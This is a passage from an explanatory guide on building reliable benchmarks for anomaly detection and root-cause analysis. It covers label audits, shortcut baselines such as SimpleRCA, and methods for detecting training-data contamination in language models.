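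To estimate the overall rate of bad cases, a builder also has to check a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose a benchmark has 300 cases, the models flag 40, and engineers find that 16 of those are bad. They then check 50 of the other 260 at random and find 2 bad ones, or 4%. That suggests about 10 bad cases among the 260, for a total of 26, or 9% of the benchmark. But 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%. The total could therefore be between 6% and 17%, so most builders would want a larger sample.

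### Blind recomputation and "cannot be determined"

Experts give better evidence about whether a label is right if they work out the answer before seeing the label. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used this approach on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models compute medical risk scores from patient notes. Its builders had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to compute the score.

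Ye and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, look for errors in the existing labels. Separately, the same model computed an answer five times per case from the note and the question alone, and an answer became the new label only if at least four runs agreed. The researchers then picked 50 cases from those where the old and new labels differed most. For most of these, a physician calculated the score without seeing either label.

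The physicians agreed with the new label in 37 of the 50 cases and with the original in 10. As in the cybersecurity audit, these cases were chosen because they looked bad, so they overstate how often the original labels are wrong. Across the whole test set, an estimated 27% of labels, at least, are probably wrong or impossible to compute. The corrected labels raised the measured accuracy of frontier models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Only one physician reviewed each case, so we don't know how often physicians would disagree with each other. Most of the new labels still rest on Gemini alone.

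Models and physicians could also answer "N/A" if the note lacked a necessary value or didn't fit the question. Without that option, a model that correctly declines to answer scores zero, while one that invents a blood pressure might score a point. Anomaly benchmarks need the same option, because engineers often have to say that the data aren't enough to identify the cause.

Unanswerable cases need as much checking as the others. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, deliberately includes questions that the given passage cannot answer. One is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", apparently because a worker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. Vendrow and colleagues removed 86 of the 250 questions they sampled from that test.

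For the web shop, a safer way is to start from a case that engineers have solved and remove the payment log. The correct answer becomes "checkout cannot connect to the payment service, and the input does not show why". A model that answers "expired certificate" gets no credit even though that is the true cause, because it could only have guessed. Before using the case, the builder has to check that the certificate doesn't also appear in checkout's own log.

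### OpenRCA and its labels

Software outages resemble the web shop case more than risk scores do. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses failures of a telecom database, a bank and an online market, taken from an annual competition on automated IT operations. In each case, a model receives the system's telemetry (its measurements, logs and call traces) and a 30-minute window. It has to name the component where the failure began, the time it began, the reason, or some combination of these. It scores a point only if everything the question asks for is right.

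The competition data contained 1,753 labelled failures. Xu and colleagues cut these to 412 to balance the data across the three systems, and three experienced engineers then checked each remaining label.

1. They extracted the telemetry of the labelled component for the 30 minutes before and after the labelled time.
2. They plotted the measurements that fit the labelled reason, such as processor measurements for a processor overload, and looked for abnormal values, for example those more than three standard deviations from the mean. If these measurements looked normal, they turned to response times, logs and traces.
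3. They removed the failure if the data were missing, if no anomaly was visible, or if the anomaly did not begin at the labelled time.

This left 335 failures. Nearly one in five of the labels checked had failed, although they came from an established competition.

The engineers initially disagreed on only 8 of the 412 cases, but their task was easy because the label told them which component to check, when, and for what. They did not check the other components. Their work therefore showed that the labelled component misbehaved in the labelled way at the labelled time, but not that an engineer without the label would pick it over dozens of others, some of which may have looked worse. The procedure also removed every failure that left no clear trace on the faulty component, and those may be the hardest to diagnose in a real outage.

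In one published example, the label lists a server called Tomcat01 as the faulty component and network latency as the reason. The model named the same server but gave packet loss as the reason. It got full marks because the question required only the component. If the question had required the reason, the model would have failed, although lost packets often cause delays and an engineer might accept either answer.

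The best result in the original tests was 11.3%, from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no model solved a question that asked for all three elements. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, ran the same agent on the newer GPT-5.2 and got between 11% and 29%, depending on the system. Their own agent reached 42% on one of two installations of the online market, using diagnostic rules derived from labelled failures on the other. Scores this low could mean that the models reason badly or that many of the cases cannot be solved.

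### What an auditor who knows the answer can establish

Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate the two explanations for 70 cases from the online market. They gave a second agent the correct answer and asked it to build a chain of evidence from the abnormal measurements, logs and traces to the labelled cause. It then compared this chain with what the first agent had done. If the evidence was there but the first agent had failed to retrieve it or had drawn the wrong conclusion, the error counted as a "reasoning gap". If the second agent found no such evidence, the error counted as "data ambiguity".

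| Part of the answer | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, 120 of the 130 errors were the agent's fault. In one case, the shipping service was reading huge amounts of data from disk. The agent noticed this and listed the service as a candidate with the correct start time, but then dismissed it because the checkout service's trouble had begun earlier. It blamed the checkout service, which had about a nineteenth as many disk reads. An auditor who knows the answer can confidently identify this kind of error, because the agent saw the evidence and explained in its notes why it discarded it.

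The auditor can also find labels that the data contradict. If the answer key names the payment service as the cause but every measurement of that service is normal, either the label is wrong or the evidence is missing. In 69 of the 70 cases, the labelled component had abnormal measurements.

But an auditor who knows the answer cannot establish that the evidence supports only that answer. An auditor who has been told about the certificate will find the certificate error in the log and look no further, while one who has been told that the new release caused the outage might build an equally good chain of evidence from the release notes. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this, calling their method an audit of evidence rather than a test of whether the cause could be identified from the data. They treat the 10 ambiguous errors as a lower bound.

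Two engineers checked a sample of 30 verdicts from the second agent. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 between the agent and one engineer, 0.92 between the agent and the other, and 0.63 between the two engineers, all with wide margins of error. The engineers had also seen the correct answers, so their agreement supports the classification as Gopal and Krishnan define it but does not remove the problem of hindsight.

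The data ambiguity category also has a weakness. One error was assigned to it because none of the 253 abnormal readings for the labelled component pointed to the labelled fault, repeated resending of network packets. The relevant measurement existed, but the program that filters telemetry for the agent used a threshold that was too high for those machines, so the fault may have been visible in the raw data.

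The timing of the cases gives more reason to suspect that some are ambiguous. Xu and colleagues describe the cases as real-world failures, but Gopal and Krishnan treat those in the online market as injected. The median gap between the online market faults was 26.6 minutes, shorter than the 30-minute window that a model receives. Of the 70 cases, 26 share their window with another labelled fault, and a window may also open while the system is still recovering from the previous fault.

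This could mislead a sensible investigator, because the earliest anomaly in an ordinary outage is a good candidate for the root cause. Gopal and Krishnan had told their agent to prefer it. On the second installation of the market, the agent placed 53% of its start times at the very edge of the window. When they deleted the instruction, that share fell to 15%, and the proportion of fully correct answers rose from 14% to 24%. They suspect that leftovers from earlier faults are responsible but have not tested this. If they are right, some of the "reasoning gaps" occurred because the window was badly cut, even though the agent reasoned well.

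A better test of whether a case can be solved is to give experts the same material the model gets, without the answer. If one of them reaches the labelled cause and can point to the evidence, the case is solvable, and the expert's notes can serve as a first draft of the evidence path. If several experts independently agree on a different cause, the label is probably wrong. If they split between two causes, the case is ambiguous.

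If nobody finds an answer, the builder can reveal the label and ask whether the experts now see what they missed. To measure the effect of hindsight, the builder could give some of the experts a false but plausible label. If those experts find it as convincing as the others find the true label, the evidence does not single out a cause.

A case that experts fail to solve may still be solvable. A single window in OpenRCA holds about 2 gigabytes of telemetry, far more than an engineer can read in an afternoon, but a model that writes search programs can at least scan all of it. A builder might therefore keep a case that no expert solved if the cause is certain because it was injected, and if a model can point to evidence that the experts agree rules out other causes.

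## Testing whether cases can be solved by a shortcut

A case can have the right label and all the evidence an expert needs and still not test reasoning. Suppose the engineer who breaks the test copy of the shop makes every certificate expire exactly on the hour, while disks fill up and servers crash at irregular times. If orders fall at exactly 14:00, a model that has learned this pattern can answer "expired certificate" without opening the payment log.

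### Four flaws in time-series benchmarks

The best-known warning about such shortcuts comes from research on detecting anomalies in time series. Around 2020, most papers in that field reported tests on a few public datasets from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a research group that had recorded server measurements. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argued that most of the series in these datasets had at least one of four flaws.

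They called one flaw triviality, and defined a series as trivial if a single line of code could pick out its anomalies using only basic operations such as means and differences. Of Yahoo's 367 series, 316 (86%) were trivial. For 193 of them, it was enough to flag every point where the series jumped by more than some number b:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > b

or the same rule without the absolute value. Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series separately, using the labels, so 86% overstates how well such a line would detect anomalies in new data. But it does show how plainly most of the anomalies stood out. In about half of the NASA series, the anomalous values differed from the normal ones by orders of magnitude.

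Another flaw was unrealistic density. Anomalies are supposed to be rare, but in some NASA series a single one filled more than half of the test data. Wu and Keogh also found wrong labels. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh counted at least seven more events that equally deserved labels, among them Independence Day and a large street protest. A program that found only those seven would have scored zero. The label for the New York marathon was probably right by accident, because the anomaly was caused by the clocks changing that day.

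The last flaw was the position of the anomalies. Many recordings stop when the machine breaks, so the anomaly is near the end, and a program that always flags the last point has a good chance of being right. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), in *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, reply that this may be natural, since systems usually work before they fail. They are right about machines, but a benchmark can still cut its recordings at random places.

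Together, the flaws made scores on these datasets nearly meaningless. To get a perfect score, a program would have had to reproduce the wrong labels, and decades-old methods could probably score 0.9.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning the datasets and released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which now has 250 series with exactly one anomaly each. A program only has to locate the anomaly, so its score is the percentage of series it gets right. Some anomalies are real and confirmed by a second instrument. For example, a subtle irregularity in a patient's pulse coincides with an obvious abnormal heartbeat in a simultaneous electrocardiogram. Others are artificial. In a recording of a limping person's right foot, the researchers replaced one step with a step of the left foot, and nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye.

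The archive fixed much of what its creators had criticised. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports that the anomaly takes up 0.34% of the median series, compared with 2.1% to 10% in older datasets. The archive is not easy either, since the best method in *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) scored 72.8 on it. But most of its anomalies are artificial (*Is it worth it?*, 2022), and every series has only one channel, whereas a shop or a factory records dozens. Correia and colleagues examined ten popular datasets with several channels and found problems in all of them. Anomalies made up between 4% and 72% of the test data. In recordings from a water treatment plant, a fixed threshold on one sensor had an F1 of 0.76, largely because one long, obvious attack accounted for about 65% of the anomalous time steps.

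A benchmark's scoring method can also allow a shortcut. For years, researchers gave a program credit for a whole anomaly if it flagged any point inside it, which let random guesses reach nearly perfect scores. Lyu tested newer scoring methods with random detectors and found that a single random run rarely came close to the best real detector. But the best of 41 random runs came close on 98% of the archive's series under one of the newer methods, and on only 8% under the method that the TSB-AD benchmark recommends.

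### Simple rules for finding the faulty service

None of this involved root causes, which might seem safe from one-line solutions. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, tested that assumption on applications made of microservices, like the web shop. They wrote a deliberately crude program called SimpleRCA, which raises alerts by three kinds of rule:

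- A measurement, such as processor load, exceeds a limit derived from its own history, for instance three standard deviations above the mean.
- A service's slow requests (the 95th percentile of its response times) take several times as long as usual, for instance three times.
- The number of log lines containing words such as ERROR, FAIL or EXCEPTION passes a fixed limit.

SimpleRCA then names the service with the most alerts as the root cause. It has no information about which service calls which.

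Fang and colleagues ran it on eleven datasets from four public benchmarks and compared its scores with other researchers' published scores for more sophisticated programs. None of those programs was a language model, but a language model can also take the shortcut of counting error messages. The scores below are the share of cases in which a program's first choice was the right service. RCAEval's figures are averages over six datasets.

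| Benchmark | Published method | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|
| RCAEval | 0.24 (BARO) | 0.58 |
| Nezha, ticket-booking system | 0.87 (Nezha) | 0.93 |
| Nezha, online shop | 0.93 (Nezha) | 0.91 |
| Eadro, ticket-booking system | 0.99 (Eadro) | 0.81 |
| Eadro, social network | 0.97 (Eadro) | 0.83 |
| AIOps-2021, online market | 0.72 (ART) | 0.63 |

SimpleRCA won on seven of the eleven datasets. Its largest wins are less impressive because they were against BARO, which uses only measurements, while SimpleRCA also uses logs and call traces. Its losses to Eadro may not mean that Eadro is the better method, since Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's high scores to similar patterns in its training and test data.

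The rules worked because in 68% of the cases, only the service where the researchers had put the fault showed pronounced symptoms. In another 18%, no service did, and in 14%, some other service looked worse than the broken one. On six of the eleven datasets, the share of cases with symptoms in the broken service alone equals SimpleRCA's score to two decimals. The match is partly due to both figures coming from similar thresholds, but it suggests that SimpleRCA was solving those cases and few others.

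In response, Fang and colleagues built a harder benchmark on a ticket-booking system with 50 services, where a request can trigger a chain of up to seven calls. They injected 9,152 faults and kept only the 1,430 that measurably slowed users' requests or made them fail. Most of the others had no effect, in some cases because they changed code that no simulated customer ever used.

On the new benchmark, eleven published methods ranked the right service first in 21% of cases on average, and the best method did so in 37%. Nezha fell to 4%, Eadro to 16% and ART to 4%. But BARO scored 36%, more than its average on RCAEval, so the new cases aren't harder for every method. SimpleRCA dropped from an average of 69% on the old datasets to 28%, which suggests that the new benchmark removed much of the shortcut. SimpleRCA still did better than seven of the eleven methods, and it had the right service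 among its top five in 80% of cases, more often than any of them.

However, the new benchmark is unsuitable for testing whether models can tell when a fault began, because every fault starts at the halfway point, after four minutes. The attacks in the water-plant recordings of Zheng and colleagues also start halfway through.

### Five tests to run before release

Suppose the builder has 200 cases from the test copy of the shop, spread over 12 services. The following tests take little effort, and none of them should produce a good score.

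The first test is to give the same answer to every case. For example, because certificates are easy to expire on purpose, 80 of a benchmark's 200 cases might involve an expired certificate, always on the payment service. Answering "payment service, expired certificate" every time would then score 40% without any data, so a model that scores 45% has shown very little. The builder can inject other faults more often, or print the 40% next to every result. Questions about time also need to be tested with a constant guess. According to Gopal and Krishnan, in one installation of OpenRCA's online market, the middle of the 30-minute window was within a minute of the true start in 8 of 70 cases.

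The next shortcut to test is a one-line threshold, such as flagging any hour with at least 30% fewer orders than the same hour a week earlier. This threshold catches the outage, because orders fell 40%, from 1,000 to 600. The case therefore can't test detection, but it can still test explanation, because the threshold doesn't show why orders fell. For a harder detection case, the certificate could expire during a sale that would otherwise have doubled orders to 2,000. Orders would then be 1,200, above the usual level, and a model would need information about the sale to detect that 800 were missing. The builder should choose the threshold using data other than the test cases, because otherwise its results will overstate how well it works.

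The third test applies SimpleRCA's rule, which names the component that looks most abnormal. In the certificate case, checkout may log thousands of failed calls while the payment service logs a handful of certificate errors. The rule then wrongly picks checkout, so a model that names the payment service has done more than count alerts. If the fault were instead a full disk on the payment service that disturbed nothing else, the rule would pick correctly, and a model could do the same just by counting alerts.

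A rule's score depends heavily on the input it gets. On OpenRCA, Gopal and Krishnan ranked components by their largest deviation from normal. The faulty one was among the top three in 64.3% of cases, compared with 52.9% for the best of four programs that infer causes from statistical patterns. But the researchers had specified for all five methods whether to look at machines, services or containers (the packages in which services run). Without that hint, the simple ranking fell to 14.3%, about what chance would give. A builder should therefore give the rule exactly the same input as the model.

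The fourth test is to show a model the question without the data. The question "Why can checkout no longer verify the payment service's identity?" strongly suggests that the answer involves a certificate. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, included a similar question, which asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. A model without the picture correctly answered that it was a flash flood or a mudflow. If the shop's questions come with a list of possible faults, the builder should also test the model on the list alone, as *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) does with answer options. A high score may come from clues in the wording, general knowledge or memorised answers.

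Benchmark builders can overlook signs of a shortcut when they interpret these results. In *QuAnTS*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions about recorded human movements. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 64.5% without the recordings and 62.9% with them. They call the first figure close to random guessing and conclude that there is no shortcut. But always giving the same answer would produce an average recall of 50% over "yes" and "no", and the model's was 65%, so something in the questions probably helped it.

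The last test keeps the question the same but removes the anomaly from the data. This is easy when a builder has planted an anomaly in a clean series, as Wu and Keogh did with the left foot, because the clean version still exists. For the shop, the builder can record the test copy for the same length of time with a valid certificate. The right answer is now that nothing is wrong, and the model must be allowed to give it. If the model still answers "expired certificate" more often than its usual guesses would explain, it is getting the answer from something other than the anomaly, perhaps a file name like cert_expiry_07. If it names some other fault, the case may be fine, but the model finds faults where there are none.

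Builders should run the last two tests several times on each model. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a model that wasn't shown the pictures solved 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but solved only 4 all three times. Most of the 67 were lucky guesses, so deleting all of them would remove many good cases.

These tests find only the shortcuts that somebody thought of or that the tested model already uses. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a wider search. The builder trains a model on most of the test's questions and answers, without the images or other data, and has it answer the rest. On one test of spatial reasoning, this raised a small model's score by 17.9 points, so the questions contained patterns that a model could learn. In the shop's benchmark, such a model might learn that questions mentioning 14:00 sharp are about certificates.

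### Keeping the easy cases

One could object that real outages are often easy to diagnose. When a disk fills up and only one service reports errors, that service is the right answer, and a model that can't find it is useless. Wu and Keogh kept some easy anomalies in their archive for this reason. One kind comes from industrial software that records missing values as −9999. Monitoring systems should catch these values, even though any threshold will do it.

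Real outages also vary widely in difficulty. *KRCA* (2026) used failures from the video platform Kuaishou, some with at most three anomalous services and others with more than 100. Prompting a language model to reason step by step worked well only on relatively simple failures, such as those with at most three anomalous services. Other agents often stopped without giving an answer on the largest failures.

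It is better to label the easy cases than to delete them. Suppose picking the most abnormal component identifies the faulty service in 120 of the shop's 200 cases, and we test two models on the same 200 cases.

| | 120 cases the rule solves | 80 cases it does not | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 120 | 0 | 60% |
| Model A | 114 | 24 | 69% |
| Model B | 96 | 42 | 69% |

A and B differ greatly in ways the total doesn't show. If nine in ten of the shop's outages are easy and the model will work alone, A is the better choice, because it would get about 89% right and B about 77%. If the engineers already use the rule and need help when it fails, B is the better choice, because it solves nearly twice as many of those cases. The builder has to take the share of easy outages from the shop's own incident records, not from the mix of injected faults.

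A simple rule may fail on some of the 80 hard cases because the evidence needed to solve them is missing, rather than because they require reasoning. In the benchmark by Fang and colleagues, almost every method scored near zero on faults that shifted a machine's clock, and the researchers suspect that the recorded data may not contain enough information to diagnose them. Before treating the hard cases as a test of reasoning, the builder should have experts try them without seeing the answers.

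## Finding and preventing contamination

A model can also get a case right because the case was in its training data. Suppose the builder publishes the shop's outage with its answer key, and a year later a company trains a new model on text from the web. When given the order counts and logs, the model may reproduce "expired certificate" from memory. Asking the question without the data won't reveal this, because the order counts and logs are what trigger the memorised answer.

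### Four degrees of exposure

*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four degrees of contamination. The table applies them to the web shop, from mildest to most severe.

| What the training data contain | Example | What the model gains |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a related topic | Articles about outages caused by expired certificates | It knows what such an outage looks like |
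| Information about the benchmark | A blog post mentioning that 40% of the cases involve certificates | It can play the odds |
| The data without labels | The order counts and logs | It knows how the log continues, perhaps including the repair |
| The data with labels | The logs and the answer key | It can recall the answer |

Mild exposure is harder to detect than severe exposure. A text search can find a copy of the answer key, but nobody can list every article a model learned about certificates from. A builder shouldn't try to remove all of those articles, since engineers also get better at their job by reading about past outages. Related text becomes a problem when it comes from the same source as the cases, such as the shop's own status page.

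In a benchmark for explanations, a model may recall the cause of an anomaly from an incident report, or from a paper that discusses the dataset, without using the data. For example, a model that has read Wu and Keogh's paper can blame the clock change for the anomaly on the day of the New York marathon as soon as it recognises the taxi data and the date. Discussion of a benchmark ranks only as information about it, the second-mildest degree of contamination, but in this case it gives away the whole answer.

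Contamination also removes the advantage of asking for a written account instead of a label. An incident report contains the failed calls, the time and the error in the payment log, so a model that has memorized the report can produce a complete account as easily as a label.

### Why old public data are exposed

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, in a stage called pretraining, and many developers don't disclose what it contains. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) names GitHub, Wikipedia and Reddit as pretraining sources that overlap with many test datasets. Anomaly benchmarks draw on the same places. LogHub, a public collection on GitHub, holds the best-known system logs. Many measurement series are available as plain tables, which text-collecting programs will pick up like any other page. The odd photographs in CAVE came from Reddit, where commenters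 may have explained the joke under the picture.

Researchers often split a log by date to prevent leakage. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) adapted models on the earlier part of each of three public logs and tested them on the later part. The logs were HDFS, from a distributed file system, and BGL and Thunderbird, from two supercomputers. Splitting by date keeps the test cases out of the adaptation stage but can't keep them out of pretraining, which was already finished. If the pretraining data included a log file, it included both parts. A date split prevents leakage from pretraining only if the test cases are newer than the model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data, and all three logs are older than the models.

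Removing duplicates has the same limitation. In *LLM meets ML*, Hadadi, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research that found HDFS and BGL test data in the training data of anomaly detectors, so they deleted every test sequence that also occurred in their own training set. This was worth doing, but it can't remove overlap with the pretraining data of their language model, Mistral.

The problem is worse for models pretrained on time series instead of text. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025) traced the data behind 22 such models, which forecast how a series will continue. Of the 401 datasets they found, only about 24 (6%) had never been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names and in different versions. One collection of electricity data is called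 "Electricity" in two repositories and "ECL" in a third, and solar data from Alabama exist at several time resolutions, both alone and as part of a national set.

A forecasting model can even benefit from series that are not in the test. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership without having trained on it. When its training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, its average error was 439. When the data continued through the test period, the error fell 43%, to 248, because the same events affect all kinds of transport.

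The Madrid series were unusually closely related, so Meyer and colleagues tried a harder case. They trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the pandemic crash of 2020. The average error up to the start of May was about 217 when the seven indices ended in December 2019 and about 190 when they continued to December 2020. The model with the later data did better in eight of ten runs. After May, the two versions were equally good. The gain is modest, but the extra data made up only about 1,600 of 205,000 data points.

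Outages at different companies can share a cause. If a cloud provider fails, hundreds of shops lose orders in the same hour, and a model trained on one shop's incident report can give the cause for all of them. A case can therefore be contaminated even if its order counts are unpublished. Meyer and colleagues, who studied forecasting rather than explanation, conclude that every test observation should be later than the training data of every model compared.

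### How much a leak adds to a score

Let a be the accuracy a model would have without any leak, c the share of cases that leaked, and m the share of leaked answers that the model can recall. If it reasons as usual about all the other cases, then

observed score = a + c × m × (1 − a)

The last factor accounts for the leaked cases that the model would have solved anyway. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorized the answers to a fifth of the cases scores 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%.

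Evertz and colleagues measured the effect on tests of finding security flaws in code. They fine-tuned a small code model on 60% of each of three datasets and tested it on another 20%, then repeated the training with a growing share of the test cases mixed in. Leaking a fifth of the test cases raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the share leaked. This is roughly what the formula gives for a model that starts at around 0.5 and memorizes every leaked answer, although F1 isn't the same as accuracy.

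The experiment is closer to a worst case than to a typical accidental leak. The model was trained only on this task, and it went through the leaked cases, with their labels, ten times. A frontier model's training data may contain a benchmark once, among trillions of words. But the conditions for a leak are common. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, and judged that 47 had leakage or probably had it. Only ten of the 47 discussed it.

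### Looking for traces in the model

An auditor with access to the training text can search it. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four ways of doing so on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training text they could inspect. All four start by cutting a test case into overlapping runs of n tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, and looking up each run in the training text. They differ in what they count:

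- the share of the case's tokens that lie in a matching run
- the share of its runs that match
- the share of tokens in matching runs, with a few mismatched tokens allowed inside a run
- the share of tokens in the single longest match, again with a few mismatches allowed.

Cases above some threshold count as contaminated. Singh and colleagues estimate how much contamination raises a model's score by subtracting its score on the clean cases from its score on all cases. For instance, if a model solves 130 of 200 cases (65%) but only 96 of the 160 clean ones (60%), the estimated gain is 5 points. The contaminated cases may simply be easier, so this difference doesn't prove that contamination raised the score.

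Counting only the longest match worked best overall. Requiring runs longer than eight tokens missed contaminated cases, as did ignoring text that occurred only once in the training data. Small edits can prevent long runs from matching. If someone has reformatted a log so that every fifteenth token differs, no run of 20 tokens will match exactly. Short runs cause false positives in logs, because programs write the same lines on every machine. A log recorded yesterday could match old training text almost line by line. Counting only the longest match should be less prone to this error, because it doesn't add up fragments from different places.

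Few outsiders can search a commercial model's training text, and a text search will miss an incident report that describes the outage in different words.

Anyone who can chat with a model can try to make it complete held-back rows. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, designed four such tests for tables of data. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do the following:

1. continue the table after its first few rows
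2. supply the next row after several consecutive rows from a random place in the table
3. fill in one missing value that is nearly unique, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals
4. give just the first token of the next row.

Nobody can work out a stranger's name or the fourth decimal of a measurement, so repeatedly reproducing such details is very strong evidence of memorisation. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six well-known tables that had been online before 2021. There was also evidence that the models had memorised rows from the middle of four of these, including the Titanic passenger list and a set of iris measurements. The tests found no evidence that they had memorised rows from five newer or less accessible tables. For one of the five, a set of credit data available only to people who registered, the models could reproduce the column names but none of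 the rows.

A model may have memorised a table without being able to recite it on request, so a failed recitation is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Bordt and colleagues say they know little about how often their tests miss memorisation.

Evertz and colleagues read a negative result more confidently. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one of their security datasets. No model completed any of them, even approximately. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 full descriptions didn't help either. They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely. But if those 1,000 included the 100 test descriptions, the fine-tuning result suggests that a model can train on a text and still fail the test. They also searched for the source projects in the web snapshots listed in the GPT-3 paper and found none, but that paper is from 2020,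 and most of the seven models are several years newer.

Other methods use the probability that a language model assigns to each token in a text, which should be higher if the model has memorised the text. The simplest method averages the log probabilities over the whole text, and another uses only the least probable tokens. Neither reliably distinguishes memorised text from predictable text. A line such as "connection closed" is predictable whether or not the model has read that log. One correction compares the model's probabilities with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another method tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's cases in their published order than in a shuffled order. This could work for a file of separate outages, but not for the lines of one log, because any model will assign a higher probability to lines in time order.

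*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on eleven open models with known training data. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a dataset the model had trained on gets a higher contamination score than one it hadn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Average surprise reached 0.585, the most surprising tokens 0.599, and the correction for compressibility 0.759. The best method, which compares a text's probabilities with and without related text before it, reached 0.961. All of these methods need the model's probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly withhold.

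Their own method works without probabilities:

1. Take a document from the dataset, cut it off partway, and have the model predict the next token.
2. Put extracts from three similar documents in front and have the model predict the same token again.
3. Note whether the extracts turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one.
4. Repeat this at 16 places in each of 100 documents, which takes 3,200 requests.

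The contamination score measures how often extracts from related documents make a model's predictions worse, as a share of the predictions they change. Such extracts usually help with unfamiliar text, but they can disrupt the recall of memorized text. For a patent that one small model had trained on, the extracts improved 2 predictions and worsened 11, a score of 0.85. For a 2025 patent the model had not seen, they improved 10 and worsened 1, a score of 0.09. Only about a tenth of all predictions change, so the method picks tokens that also occur in the extracts, where changes are more common.

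The method had an AUC of 0.952 on the eleven open models, against 0.732 for the best older method that needs only the model's output. It mostly failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and produced the expected token at about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. The method also needs a provider that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers no longer allow this.

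Lau and colleagues expect the method to lose sensitivity as models improve, because few predictions can change when a model already gets nearly all of them right. Log lines are easy to predict, so the method may already be weak on logs.

The remaining method compares cases from before and after the training cutoff, and requires only the cutoff and the date of each case. Bordt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the next day's value of the NASDAQ stock index from the previous 20 days. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which was within its training period, and 1.30% for 2022, which was not. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% for 2022. Since 2020 included the pandemic crash and was not an easy year to predict, memorization of the 2020 values is by far the best explanation.

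Evertz and colleagues also recommend this comparison but write that a significant drop after the cutoff may indicate the absence of leakage. This looks like a slip, because leakage would produce such a drop.

Smaller drops are harder to interpret, since newer outages may be more difficult. The builder can check this with a simple rule that cannot memorize cases, such as naming the most abnormal component. If the model falls from 70% to 55% and the rule stays at 60%, the model may well have memorized some of the older cases. If the rule also falls by 15 points, the newer cases are probably harder. The builder should also record when the cause of each outage became public. An outage in May with an incident report in September can still be a fair test for a model whose training data end in July, if nobody discussed the cause earlier.

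### Does a low score without examples rule out memory?

Researchers often use a quicker argument against memorisation in log parsing, the task of separating the fixed text in a log line from the parts that vary. For example, the correct template for "Received block 4 from 12.2.1.6" is "Received block <*> from <*>". A model usually gets a few solved examples in its prompt. When researchers remove them, its score drops sharply, and they conclude that it hasn't memorised the templates.

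*Prompting for Automatic Log Template Extraction* (2023) found that GPT-3 produced only invalid output without examples, and considered the threat of leakage negligible. *LILAC* (2023) and *LUNAR* (2024) make a similar argument. A review, *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025), repeats it, and *VarParser* (2026) still relies on it.

A large gain from examples doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model may have memorised a log and still fail to reproduce it without examples. GPT-3's invalid output means that the prompt hadn't made clear what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Examples supply the format, and if they come from the same log, they also identify the log. Bordt and colleagues put solved examples in their prompts because this helps to get memorised rows out of a chat model.

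If a model gets 20% right without examples, it recalled at most 20% of the answers under those conditions. But this doesn't limit how many answers it recalled when given examples or additional software, which is how it got the high score that the papers report.

*Stronger, Cheaper and Demonstration-Free Log Parsing with LLMs* (2024) cites the drop in scores without solved examples in earlier research as a sign that memorisation is improbable. But its own system groups 97.2% of log lines correctly without any solved examples, and by the same reasoning that high score would be evidence of memorisation. Probably neither score is strong evidence either way, because the new system shows the model several similar lines at once, which makes the varying parts easy to see.

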